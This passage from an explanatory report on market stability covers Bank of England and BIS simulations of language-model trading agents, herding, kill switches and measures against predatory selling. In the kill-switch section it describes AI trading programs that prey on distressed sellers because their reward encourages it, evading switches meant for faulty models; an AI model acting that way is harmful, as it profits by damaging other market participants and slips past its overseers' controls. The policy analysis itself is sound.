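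Emergency purchases can also conflict with other goals. The Bank of England had planned to start selling gilts that autumn to help reduce inflation, but had to delay the sales. The underlying risk also remains. The Bank said in its November 2026 report that heavily indebted hedge funds follow similar strategies in many government bond markets, and that sales by such funds had apparently contributed to a rise in French yields.

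### The Bank of England's simulations and the idea of a kill switch

In April 2026, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI agents trading in financial markets. They wanted to learn when such agents would herd, all buying or selling together, and so worsen a period of stress.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), owned by central banks, announced a project of this kind on June 4, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The BIS also plans to examine whether the models amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour.

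The project is about how agents divide money between assets and whether their choices are correlated. A predator sells because another trader has to, so someone studying herding could miss predatory selling or mistake it for a panic. The same simulator would be useful for studying predation if it included a fund with a margin requirement and recorded how much the fund receives when it has to sell.

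In a speech on June 30 at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Breeden said the simulations could be used to explore whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals. She said they could also show whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She didn't propose either measure as a rule.

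The choice of policy goal would matter a great deal. A program rewarded for limiting overshooting would favour the batch auction, which steadies the price but leaves the seller with 864. Rewarding the program for the seller's receipts instead would help the seller more, but the program would need to know who the seller was, and it might support a price that ought to fall.

A kill switch for faulty models would probably miss predation, because a program that preys on a distressed trader is doing what its reward encourages. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee similarly said in November that AI agents that move money quickly could put pressure on liquidity even if each one worked as intended. A switch triggered by falling prices would stop predators whatever their goals, but it would also stop programs that were buying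 from the distressed trader.

Any intervention would probably start informally. Hall told Members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank would tend to raise a concern first with the firms involved and then with regulators, according to Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That might work for a flaw that a firm finds in testing, but it would be far too slow for a forced sale that ends within hours. Business Quarter reports that the Committee wants stronger safeguards as firms give agents more authority.

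### Which measures work without proof of predation

Because predation is so hard to recognise, the table ranks the measures by how much anyone has to detect or prove before they work, starting with the least demanding.

| Measure | What someone has to establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reserves | Nothing | Lower returns for the fund |
| Delayed or aggregated disclosure | Nothing | Lenders and investors know less |
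| Speed limits | Nothing | Slower hedging and slower buying |
| Halts with auctions, short-sale limits | That the price has fallen | Lost trading and less accurate prices |
| Block sales and default auctions | That a trader has to sell or has failed | A poor price if few firms bid |
| Rescues and emergency purchases | That a failure threatens others | Moral hazard and public or lenders' money |
| Tests in simulated distress | That the program harms a simulated seller | Expensive tests that may not match real markets |
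| Reward penalties for predatory sales | Which real sales are predatory | Lost profit and less help for sellers |
| Bans on forcing a liquidation | The trader's intent, or that the trades had no other purpose | Long cases and uncertainty for honest short sellers |

A halt is easy to use because it needs only a price trigger, but the seller in the two-trader example gains nothing from it. Cash reserves do much more for the fund that holds them, because they can prevent the forced sale that a predator would exploit. They work equally well against a human predator and a learning trader. But each fund pays for its own reserves, while other funds share the benefit of a calmer market, so funds left to themselves will probably hold too little. That is a good reason for regulators to set a minimum reserve, and to keep emergency purchases for price falls that exhaust it.
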